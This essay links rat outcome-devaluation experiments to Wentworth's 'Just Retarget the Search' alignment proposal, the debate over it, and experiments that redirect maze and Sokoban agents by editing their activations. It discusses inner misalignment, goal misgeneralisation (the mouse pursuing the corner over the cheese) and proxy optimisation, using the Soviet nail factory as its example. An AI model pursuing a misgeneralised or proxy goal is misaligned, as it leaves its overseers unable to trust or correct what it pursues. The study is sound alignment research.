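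Outcome devaluation distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits. After training a rat to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rat then gets another chance to press the lever. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the loss of value should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces this food and takes the food's present value into account. Less pressing therefore indicates a goal-directed action, and unchanged pressing indicates a habit.

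The lever delivers no food during the test, a condition called extinction. If pellets still arrived, even a rat acting purely from habit could learn to stop, because each press would produce something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that the lever gives this food and that this food is bad. But rats tend to press less anyway when no food comes, so the experiment needs a comparison group.

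In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. When the lever no longer produced food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the other group in both experiments. General sickness or a dislike of the box can't easily explain this difference, because both groups had learned to avoid a food. A later test, in which the rats could learn to press again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

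If a rat keeps pressing a lever after its reward has been devalued, its behavior is harder to interpret than if it presses less. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe experiments in which rats became ill once after earning sugar solution. The rats went on pressing the lever as before unless they had a chance to taste the sugar again before the test. Apparently the illness didn't immediately lower the value that guided their pressing, and they had to discover that they now disliked the taste. Rats that hadn't discovered this could seem to press out of habit while working for something they still valued.

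The psychologist Robert Rescorla found instead that rats worked less for a food paired with illness even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the action's position in a sequence explained the disagreement. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. They made half of the rats ill immediately after a session with sugar and the other half six hours later. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed less of the second action, which directly produced the sugar, than the other group, but the groups didn't differ on the first action. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. So a single rat can appear goal-directed or habitual depending on which of its actions the experimenter measures.

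Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that incomplete devaluation leads researchers to classify goal-directed actions as habits. If the animal still wants the reward, it may keep acting to get it, which can look the same as acting out of habit.

### Does practice turn actions into habits?

The psychologist Christopher Adams found that the result of the test can depend on how long the rats have practised. After moderate training, devaluing the food reduced pressing, but after extensive training the rats kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of studies that replicated this. The usual explanation is that two systems control behaviour, and repetition shifts control from the goal-directed system to the habitual one. If so, an action that starts out goal-directed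 can stop being so with practice, even though it looks the same.

The amount of practice doesn't reliably predict when this happens, though. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that devaluation still reduced pressing for alcohol after at least 100 training sessions, although some rats had become less sensitive to it and others more. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* found that rats became insensitive within six sessions when a lever sliding into the box signaled each trial. A clear signal to act may encourage habits more than repetition does.

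Sensitivity to devaluation can even increase early in training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation reduced pressing in rats with 16 sessions of training but not in those with two or eight. Too much practice can hardly explain why the rats with less training were insensitive.

Evidence from people is weaker. De Wit and colleagues knew of only one published experiment in which more practice had made people less sensitive to devaluation. Its 31 participants pressed keys for snacks over one day or three, then ate their fill of one of the snacks. De Wit's team tried and failed five times between 2011 and 2016 to show an effect of practice, including in two attempts to replicate the snack experiment.

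In one of their own designs, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist on that side. Some had six training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected side. Perhaps 99 trials were too few, or perhaps people can easily overrule a habit when they have just heard that a shock is impossible. De Wit and colleagues also stress that when someone does keep pressing, the test doesn't show whether a habit is unusually strong or goal-directed control is unusually weak.

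### Changing the value and leaving the lever alone

Teaching a rat that the lever no longer produces food, making it drowsy or injuring its paw could all make it press less, but none of these would show that it had been pressing for the sake of the food. Devaluation is informative because it changes how much the rat values the food without changing what it has learned about the lever. The rat learns about the food away from the lever, the test gives it no new information about what pressing produces, and comparison with the group averse to the free food controls for the general effects of illness. Changing a neural network can likewise shift its behaviour without showing that the network had a goal.

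In devaluation, the experimenter changes the rat's preferences through food and an injection, so it isn't strictly an internal edit. The simplest form also doesn't redirect the rat, because a rat that stops pressing may just do nothing. Rescorla's experiments, which Balleine and colleagues describe, came closer to redirection. Rats learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for the other, and the two rewards were food pellets and sugar solution. Rescorla then paired one reward with illness and let the rats choose between the lever and the chain, neither of which delivered anything during the test. They performed less of the action that had earned the devalued reward. A general loss of appetite or energy would have reduced both actions, so the change must have depended on what each action had produced.

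## The proposal to retarget a learned search process

In August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. If training produces a system that plans by searching, and the search takes its target from a separate part of the system, an engineer could replace that target with a better one. The strategy would rely on a separation similar to the one in rats, where devaluing a food changes what a rat does because its knowledge of the lever is separate from how much it wants the food.

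Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. Wentworth had noticed that people with complicated alignment schemes often added that great interpretability tools would make their schemes work much better. He argued that with tools that good, one could align the system directly, without the scheme.

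### Two assumptions and three steps

The proposal assumes that training gives the AI a general-purpose search process, for the same reasons that Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce internal optimisers. It also assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* quotes as the claim that many kinds of cognitive architecture will learn approximately the same high-level concepts.

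Wentworth often illustrates the hypothesis with a box of gas, most recently in *The Plan* (2025), one of his yearly research updates. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, an observer who began with even slight uncertainty can use only the gas's total energy, number of molecules and volume to predict its behavior. This is true for a human, an alien and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), so all three should describe the gas with the same few numbers. If "what the user intends" is a natural concept in the same way, a capable AI should have its own version of it.

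Given both assumptions, the engineer takes three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the desired target, which might be human values, the user's intention, or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction).
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The last step is the kind of internal edit that the retargetability test requires. Wentworth thought the engineer would probably have to compose the target in the AI's own "concept-language", because a ready-made concept might not exist. He also thought the engineer would have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting while the search was only partly formed, so that a misaligned AI didn't emerge first.

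Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing a good target, from inner alignment, which is making the system pursue it. Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner problem, since the engineer sets the target directly. The outer problem remains, and because a slightly wrong target could be fatal with a superintelligence, he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on one. He recommends it as a baseline, a simple plan whose gaps are easy to see.

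He also pointed out that if either assumption failed, many rival schemes would be damaged too, and the AI might not be very dangerous anyway. The second point holds only if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, which Wentworth offered as a possibility.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the plan was an interesting baseline, but preferred schemes that can use weaker tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue against each other. Even if they can prove only which neurons are active, one could still point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because the engineer has to find the whole search and the right concept. Another commenter thought that reading the search's target would be valuable even if nobody could change it, because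 developers could restart training with different settings until the target was right.

### What Wentworth means by search

Wentworth counts any process as general-purpose search if it turns goals from a broad class into plans that achieve them. He wrote his essay on the subject to correct readers who took "search" to mean listing possible plans and checking each one. Whether the process works depends on the consequences of its plans, but the process itself may spend little time evaluating consequences. It also need not solve every possible problem, which would be computationally infeasible.

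His example is someone planning a trip to the grocery store. Their calendar is tight, so they first look for a free slot. There are shops everywhere, so choosing one can wait. They then realise that frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a slot at the end of the day. By this point they have ruled out a huge number of plans without listing any of them in full.

Matrix inversion also fits the definition, since it is a fixed calculation that solves a whole family of equations. Oliver Sourbut raised this in a comment and preferred to reserve "search" for processes that propose options and then weigh them. The broad definition does little harm for retargeting, because retargeting depends on whether the process accepts many goals, and a fixed formula can do that just as the grid path-finder does.

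### Why training might produce a search that accepts any goal

Wentworth starts from the premise that training favours compact solutions. A network usually has more weights than a solution needs, and the weights a solution doesn't depend on can take any value. More of the possible networks therefore implement a solution that depends on fewer weights, so training is more likely to find one of them. If each weight had only ten possible values, for example, a solution that fixed 95 weights would be 100,000 times as common as one that fixed 100.

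Like Hubinger and colleagues, Wentworth adds that varied tasks favour general methods, so a compact system will tend to use a few general components instead of many specialised ones. Thane Ruthenis commented that the world also favours general methods, because agents keep running into problems whose answers they can't have memorised. Wentworth agreed that his essay should have included this point.

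These premises favour general methods but don't explain why the goal should be replaceable. To explain that, Wentworth relies on recursion, in which a process uses itself to solve parts of its own problem. For example, a search planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. That is another route-finding problem, so the search can call itself with different endpoints. One process that accepts any endpoints takes less space than a separate process for each part of the journey.

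Splitting a problem into parts can greatly reduce the number of plans to search. With ten options at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible plans. If the planner already knows good stopping points ten steps apart, it faces ten problems with 10^10 plans each, or 10^11 in total, although finding those stopping points is much of the work. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 post based on research at the AI company Conjecture, points out that this reason for retargetability applies even to a system trained on a single target, as long as it splits the problem into parts with their own targets.

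### Does training select for compactness?

Ivan Vendrov rejected the premise about compactness in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He compared evolution with gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. An animal's design has to pass through a small genome, so evolution favours designs that can be encoded compactly. Gradient descent currently has no such bottleneck, and networks have more than enough weights. Vendrov allowed that future training methods might have one, for example if they spread the work over many computers with slow connections between them.

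Vendrov added in a comment on Wentworth's essay on search that weight decay, a common training technique, favours networks whose weights have a small sum of squares. Such networks don't necessarily have short descriptions. For example, a thousand unrelated weights of about 0.01 have a sum of squares of only about 0.1 but take a lot of space to list, while a single weight of 10 has a sum of squares of 100 but takes very little space to describe.

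Vendrov also argued that if compact solutions left most weights free, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but he wrote in 2022 that performance collapsed after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half would already be a lot. He added that the freedom might lie in combinations of weights, in which case deleting individual weights wouldn't reveal it. Bushnaq also had unpublished mathematics suggesting that favoring small weights might have similar effects to favoring short descriptions. Vendrov said this would change his mind if it held up. The argument also requires that a search process be the more compact solution for a real network, which neither of them had shown.

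Vendrov did move towards Wentworth's view on other grounds. He accepted that general methods for generating shortcuts were a strong reason to expect inner search, and that recursion was an even stronger one, but only in networks that can loop. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. *Searching for Search* explains that a layer can't pass information back to itself, so the network would need to learn a separate copy of a subroutine for each use within a single prediction. This removes much of the advantage of recursion. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can get around this limit, since each new word starts another pass through the same layers.

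### A maze without walls

Any practical search needs heuristics, which are shortcuts for choosing which options to examine first. If every goal needed its own heuristics, replacing the goal would leave the search with useless ones. Wentworth answers that general methods can produce heuristics on demand, and that many heuristics work for a wide range of goals.

The best-understood way to produce them is problem relaxation. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. The shopper does this by considering only the calendar at first.

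A planner in a maze can ignore the walls and estimate the distance to the exit as a straight line, which is easy to calculate. A*, a standard path-finding method, uses this estimate to choose which square to explore next. It adds the steps already taken to the estimated distance remaining and picks the square with the lowest total. Suppose the search has followed two corridors for five steps each. In the left corridor, it has reached a square 6 columns and 8 rows from the exit, a straight-line distance of 10. In the right corridor, it has reached a square 3 columns and 4 rows from the exit, a distance of 5. The totals are 15 and 10, so A* continues along the right corridor and returns to the left one if the right is a dead end.

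A* calculates these estimates from the coordinates of the exit, so an engineer who overwrites the coordinates doesn't need to supply a new heuristic. Relaxation explains how a small edit can preserve competence even when the search depends on shortcuts.

Wentworth's other answer is that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, looking for a free slot first helps a busy person plan a holiday, a workout or a meeting, but it is a poor rule for someone with plenty of time. Straight-line distance helps in planning road trips between most pairs of cities. He attributes this to the constraints shared by problems in the same environment, such as the laws of physics, human laws, and limited time and money. Relaxing these constraints produces heuristics that work for many goals.

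How well a learned search process can be retargeted depends on how different the new goal is from the old one. Straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for planning a route to almost any city, but Wentworth notes that it is little use for moderating online debates. Switching an AI from maximising profit to respecting the user's intentions may be more like moving from route planning to moderation than like changing the destination.

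### Shah on the cost of search

Shah doubted that training would produce retargetable search. He considered this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he thought the arguments for it were weak. He also thought that search required too much computation, since a model that can perform 10^15 operations can't choose the best of 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence would be in generating those plans, and changing how the model chose between them might achieve little.

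Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be describing brute force, which A* and similar methods avoid. Shah thought A* made the difficulty worse, because its heuristics are specific to the setting and the goal, and would have to become much more specialised to power an advanced AI. An engineer would then have to replace the heuristics along with the goal, without knowing how. Wentworth answered with relaxation and the maze.

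The maze shows that a heuristic can adjust to a new goal by itself, but the heuristics of a powerful AI might not. Shah distinguished two designs. In one, the whole AI is a search with a single permanent goal. Training would then probably build in shortcuts that suit only that goal, since the system would never need any others. In the other, the search is a subroutine that receives many different problems from the rest of the AI. Wentworth said he had roughly the second design in mind, with heuristics that the subroutine generates itself or takes from a general-purpose library.

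### Stockfish and the pawns

Another commenter in the same thread used the chess engine Stockfish to argue that the best optimisers for a fixed amount of computing can't be generally retargetable. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves, and one could point that part of it at another goal. But it owes its speed to specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. Suppose someone wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. Judgements about winning would no longer help, and someone would have to recompute its entire table of solved endgames. (Taken literally, the new goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. Keeping as many pawns as possible until the end of the game would make the same point.)

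The commenter said that equally good heuristics for pawns might not exist. If they do, finding them would probably take a separate learning process as long as the original one. Likewise, an AI might have a good concept of human values and still be bad at predicting how its actions would affect them in the long run.

In the retargetability test, this is a failure to preserve competence. The edited engine still has the rules of chess and can still look ahead, so it would pursue pawns to some extent, but much less efficiently than it pursued wins. Counting the retraining as part of the edit doesn't help, because the edit is then no longer small. But specialisation makes a system better at reaching its target as well as harder to redirect, so it would be odd to conclude that Stockfish pursues winning less than a weaker engine that examines moves without specialised judgement.

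One reply was that highly specialised systems aren't the ones to worry about. An artificial general intelligence has to handle many tasks and environments, so its methods should carry over to new goals. The Stockfish commenter answered that general intelligences still have strengths and weaknesses. People are far better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. They also build specialised tools for tasks they can't do well themselves. A retargeted AI might do the same, and might find it easy to build tools that optimise something measurable but hard to build tools that optimise human values.

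By this point the commenters were arguing about how well a retargeted system has to perform. The one defending retargeting expected AIs to pursue human values inefficiently but well enough, provided that engineers retargeted all the relevant ones. The Stockfish commenter feared that even under moderate competition, rivals that had not been retargeted would outcompete these AIs, because a specialised heuristic can make a system many times faster. For example, shuffling a list at random until it is sorted takes astronomically longer than using a good sorting algorithm. For testing whether a system has a goal, losing to a rival matters less than whether the system still reaches the new target reliably.

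### Which of many targets is the goal?

Wentworth's search subroutine avoids having one set of shortcuts for one permanent goal. But if the search receives a new subgoal every few moments, Shah asked, what is the system's own objective? Some other part of the system has to choose each subgoal. Shah wondered whether Wentworth meant to replace that part with a fixed concept such as "human values". He also asked why, if an AI could still work after this change, training wouldn't already have done the same thing with the concept of reward.

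Wentworth answered that engineers should retarget only the "outermost call". A search can call itself to solve part of a problem, and that call can make further calls. The outermost call is the first one. The engineer changes its target, and the search then sets whatever subgoals it needs.

The drive to Seattle shows why the level of the target matters. While the program is planning the first leg, its current target is Sacramento. Changing that target to Las Vegas produces a route to Las Vegas. If the program then checks where it is, it will plan the rest of the journey from there and still reach Seattle, by a long detour. Changing the outermost target from Seattle to Denver also changes the stops along the way. An experimenter who watched only the first leg might not be able to tell which edit had changed the final destination. To find the outermost target, the experimenter has to see which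 change persists after the program completes or abandons its subgoals.

In ordinary software, the call stack lists unfinished calls in order. A trained network may have no such readable record. *Searching for Search* notes that the target is a coordinate in A* and a function that scores positions in some game-playing programs, and that nobody knows what form it would take in a learned search. A chess network might search for ways to handle threats and never refer directly to winning. An experimenter could find a real target without knowing how far down the series of calls it lies.

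Shah accepted that a network could learn such an architecture, and saw no very strong reason retargeting would fail on it. But he expected real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

Wentworth's answer also assumes that the outermost process is itself a search with a target. But habits, instructions and passing drives might decide what the system works on next. The system would then resemble the navigation program with no destination, and an engineer who gave it a fixed target would be adding a goal rather than replacing one.

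### Could someone retarget a person?

Shah asked Wentworth whether one could easily retarget an adult human if one fully understood the brain and could edit it. Shah expected not. Wentworth thought one basically could, though the result would be very unlike a normal person.

Wentworth's evidence was the variety of jobs that people take on. Within a couple of years, one acquaintance had built a prototype office, settled neighbours' complaints at a party and found housing for 13 people at two days' notice. He had done most of these things only once. Wentworth argued that people therefore have some process that accepts new problems, and that we retarget it all the time. Somebody whose search had one fixed target would pursue that target single-mindedly. But Wentworth thought most people seldom use this process and mostly repeat stored solutions.

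The argument resumed in the comments on the 2025 edition of *The Plan*. One commenter thought that values are spread messily across a mind, so replacing them with something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind. They imagined editing a person to prove the Riemann hypothesis, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life there. This goal is simpler than human values, but they could not think of an edit that seemed likely to install it.

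The same commenter conceded that a century or so of philosophy and neuroscience might make it possible to interest someone in a mathematical problem for ten minutes, but said the person's habits, drives and principles would then take over again. The commenter therefore thought it was a mistake to infer from a retargetable search ability that the whole mind has a slot for its ultimate goal.

Another commenter was optimistic because people can imagine having quite different goals and make plans for them that aren't much worse than their ordinary ones. This suggests that, at least over short periods, the ability to plan is largely independent of the goal. An edit that started this kind of imagining and kept it going would already redirect a great deal of competence. Nobody in the exchange thought real engineers would do it this way, but the example suggests what they would look for.

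To test the idea over a longer period, the sceptic imagined a clever person alone for 50 years on an island with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a single small edit at the start could make them spend much of that time on one hard problem in algebraic number theory. Sooner or later the person would ask why they were working on it. Removing their ability to ask would probably ruin the mathematics, because solving a hard problem depends on being free to ask which questions are worth pursuing.

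The sceptic looked for ways round this. False memories of a promised reward might keep the person working, but anyone who could make the promise convincing could probably offer a real reward and skip the edit. The edit might instead make the person fascinated by the problem, as Andrew Wiles was by Fermat's Last Theorem. That could work for a mathematician already close to the subject, but anyone else would lack the related ideas from which the interest would have to grow. After a few hours' thought, the sceptic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided one accepted perhaps a tenth of the person's full effort. The sceptic also thought repeated edits more promising than a single one. An AI that kept developing would be harder still to retarget, because the edit would have to survive all the later changes.

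The two sides agree more than they seem to. A person's ability to work on an assigned problem for an afternoon is good evidence of a search that accepts many targets. But the variety of a person's jobs is little evidence of whether that search serves a single outermost target for decades.

### Pointing the search at the intended concept

An engineer who has found the outermost target and can overwrite it still has to replace it with the right one. In *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth moved away from human values as the immediate target. He wanted instead to find out by experiment which of several candidates, including corrigibility and imitation of humans, an AI's concept-language expresses naturally.

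*The Plan* (2023) explains why existing editing methods aren't good enough. ROME, for example, slightly changes a language model's weights to alter a fact it has learned, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wentworth objected that such methods don't work robustly, because the parts they edit tend to represent several unrelated things. He blamed researchers for choosing units that are easy to measure, such as neurons, without discovering which units the network actually uses. Reliably translating a human concept into the network's units also requires a precise account of that concept, so that people can check that the two match.

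The match doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to hold everywhere the search might look. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is and V(x) the score the search maximises, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x is the outcome with the highest V and y the one with the highest U, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

The search therefore loses at most 2ε by using the approximate score. The guarantee fails if U and V differ by more than ε anywhere. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory. When planners judged it by the number of nails, it made huge quantities of useless tacks, and when they judged it by weight, it made big lumps of metal. Either measure might have described an ordinary factory's output reasonably well, but neither did once the factory tried to maximise it. A powerful search would likewise look for outcomes that score highly but have little real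 value.

Learning can also change what a concept covers. Suppose an AI uses "fish" for everything that swims in the sea, and an engineer gives it the goal of protecting fish. If it later learns anatomy, its goal might or might not still include whales, and the original edit doesn't determine which. Wentworth recognised this problem in 2022 and wanted the AI to be competent enough to preserve its target through such changes. Another comment on his proposal raises a difficulty early in training, when the system may already be acting but hasn't yet learned the concept its designers want it to pursue.

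At the end of 2025, retargeting the search was still the last step of Wentworth's plan, but he was working on natural abstraction. He and his collaborator had spent 2023 and 2024 mainly on "natural latents", a mathematical account of information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. For example, each small region of a gas gives roughly the same estimate of the whole gas's energy. *The Plan* (2025) describes this work as one foothold and says the next is still unknown. In particular, Wentworth and his collaborator didn't know how networks represent the structure of their environment, which an engineer would need to know to find the target concept.

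Some critics doubt that this work will reach the concepts that matter. A commenter on the 2025 update thought that love, humour and perhaps consciousness might be natural concepts for humans but not for an AI with a different kind of mind. A reply said that building an AI more like a human mind might make it more likely to have the right concepts without making them any easier to find. Another commenter complained that Wentworth was trying to get a general theory of concepts from a few very simple examples.

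*Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* reports that the researcher known as Davidad has become much less worried about AI catastrophe, because models seem to be learning a natural abstraction of "the Good". Davidad's stated view for 2025–2026 is that the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts. If that is right, it supports Wentworth's assumption about concepts. It is weaker evidence about search, since a model can understand what is good without containing a process that aims at it. But Davidad also thinks that current models are already drawn towards the good. If so, there would be little need to retarget them.

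Shah remained sceptical about search after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer. He had always expected longer thinking to improve results, but he considered this very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs would have such a goal. Ruthenis argued that such models might be easy to redirect by changing the prompt or the component that judges candidate answers. Shah agreed that this would work for systems in the near future. Changing the prompt, however, does not edit the model's internals.

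## Experiments that redirect trained agents

Experiments can settle part of Wentworth and Shah's disagreement about what training puts inside a network. Since 2023, several teams have edited small trained networks that navigate mazes or push boxes, and recorded what the edited networks did.

An edit can change an agent's target, or only its plan for reaching the same target, as when a driver headed to Seattle picks a new first stop. The agent's next move doesn't always show which has changed, so the experimenter has to check where the agent ends up and whether it returns to its old target after the editing stops.

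### A mouse with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of these experiments, which used a network with 3.5 million weights that steers a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network on 100,000 mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put.

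The mouse always starts in the bottom left corner of the maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares, so finding the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward. Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it passed the turning that led to the cheese and continued towards the top right corner.

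These mazes have no loops. The direct routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same, then split at a point Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In 5,239 runs through mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

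Mini and colleagues found that the mouse was more attracted to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance wouldn't affect a planner that minimised steps, because the mouse can't walk through walls. The researchers concluded that the network has at least two goals, and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

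Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, each with the cheese in a different-sized region of the top right corner. The two networks trained with the smallest regions (1 × 1 and 2 × 2 squares) never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. The other 13 sometimes did, and broadly the same distances predicted when they would.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through its layers, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels, which hold 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which the high numbers appeared at the position of the cheese and moved when the cheese moved.

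A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting the mouse's behavior, so the researchers ran the network on a second maze, copied the 11 channels' activations, and pasted them into a run on the first maze. If the channels pass only the cheese's location to the rest of the network, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese were in that other place.

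Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese locations differed, and in 11 percent when they matched. The changes when the locations matched suggest that the channels also carry some other information about the maze.

Mini and colleagues found a weaker result in a second measurement, which averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping the 11 channels shifted the probabilities by 1.26 percentage points when the second maze was chosen at random and by 0.88 points when its cheese was in the same place. Swapping 11 other channels shifted them by 0.54 and 0.60 points, respectively. The cheese's location therefore explains only part of the 11 channels' effect, although averaging over all squares can hide a large effect at the few squares where the mouse has to choose.

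The swap also failed in a consistent way. The mouse went to the top right corner when the pasted channels placed the cheese near there, but in most of the examples it also headed there when they placed the cheese in the bottom right corner.

### Moving the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues then tried to redirect the mouse without using a second maze. In channel 55, one of the 11 channels, they set a single activation to +5.5 at each step and left the other 32,767 as the network had computed them. The activation's position in its 16 × 16 grid corresponds to a position in the maze. In many cases the mouse ignored the real cheese and went to the region corresponding to the edited activation.

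This edit is very small. The experimenter uses the same rule for every square, writing a high number at the matching position in the channel, and doesn't have to work out a route. But the mouse sometimes ignored the marked position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure how well the edit worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the probabilities that the edited network gave to the moves on the direct route. If the route has n steps and the network gives the correct moves probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is their geometric mean:

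score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Taking the nth root makes short and long routes comparable. A network that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2 on any route, and one that always followed the route would score 1.

On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. Mini and colleagues tuned both values to make the edits work as well as possible.

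These scores are per-move probabilities, not success rates. On a 20-step route, a score of 0.647 gives the mouse about a one in 6,000 chance of making every move correctly at the first attempt, since 0.647²⁰ ≈ 0.00017. A score of 0.695 raises this to about one in 1,400, so the difference between the two edits is larger than it looks. The mouse can still arrive after pauses and wrong turns, which the score doesn't count, but neither edit produces routes nearly as efficient as the grid path-finder's.

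Placing real cheese on a square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found. Editing 11 channels leaves these unchanged, so they still represent the chosen square as having no cheese.

Success also depended on where the square was. The unedited network already gives high probabilities to moves along the route from the bottom left to the top right, so the edited network scored well on squares on or near that route. Its scores fell as squares got further from the route and as mazes got larger. At every distance, though, it still scored higher on average than the unedited network did for the same squares. The mouse seems to have kept some of its attraction to the top-right corner regardless of where the edit indicated the cheese was.

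### Vectors that work in one direction

A steering vector is a fixed pattern that an experimenter adds to a network's activations to change its behaviour without retraining. Mini and colleagues made one for cheese by running the network twice at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracting the second set of activations from the first:

cheese vector = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese).

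They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every step. A multiple of −1 made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. A multiple of +1 didn't change how often it turned that way.

The arithmetic explains part of this. On the starting square, subtracting the vector gives

A(with cheese) − [A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)] = A(without cheese),

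so the later layers receive exactly what they would have received if there had been no cheese. On other squares the match is only approximate, because the activations there are different. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The edit may therefore change what the network detects and leave what it pursues alone.

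The researchers made another vector for the top-right corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a square higher up in that corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, including in mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

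Each of these vectors changed the mouse's choices in only one direction, unlike a thermostat's set point, which can go up or down. But the two vectors worked in combination, and adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector sent the mouse past the cheese and into the corner. This surprised Mini and colleagues because training had never exposed the network to such additions.

### Sending a box the long way round

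The edits to the cheese channels changed where the mouse finished, while experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban mostly changed how an agent got to the same finish. In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four marked squares. It can't pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make a level impossible.

Two teams studied a type of network that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. These networks have no built-in model of the game, yet they play about as well as programs that have one. They carry activations from one move to the next, and they solve more levels if the experimenter makes them wait a few steps before moving, which suggests that they use the time to plan.

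In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan with linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time.

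To test whether the network follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues added their own to its activations. A probe has one list of weights for each answer, and adding the list for "left" to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to read "left" there. They designed two types of levels, each with a short route and a long one, and made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. In the first type, the player had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes. In the second, the player had to push one box to a marked square. The unedited network took the short route in both. Bush and colleagues then wrote "never" along the short route and put a single arrow at the start of the long one.

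An edit counted as successful only if the network took the long route and still solved the level. In the walking levels, 90 to 99 percent of edits succeeded, depending on which of the network's three layers Bush and colleagues edited. In the box levels, 56 to 81 percent did. Edits using random vectors of a similar size succeeded in about 30 percent of the walking levels and in 4 to 32 percent of the box levels.

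Bush and colleagues read the arrows again four steps into an edited level. The arrows they had not written had also changed and now formed the long route. The network had apparently built a new plan around the edit. The boxes still finished on the marked squares, so the target was the same.

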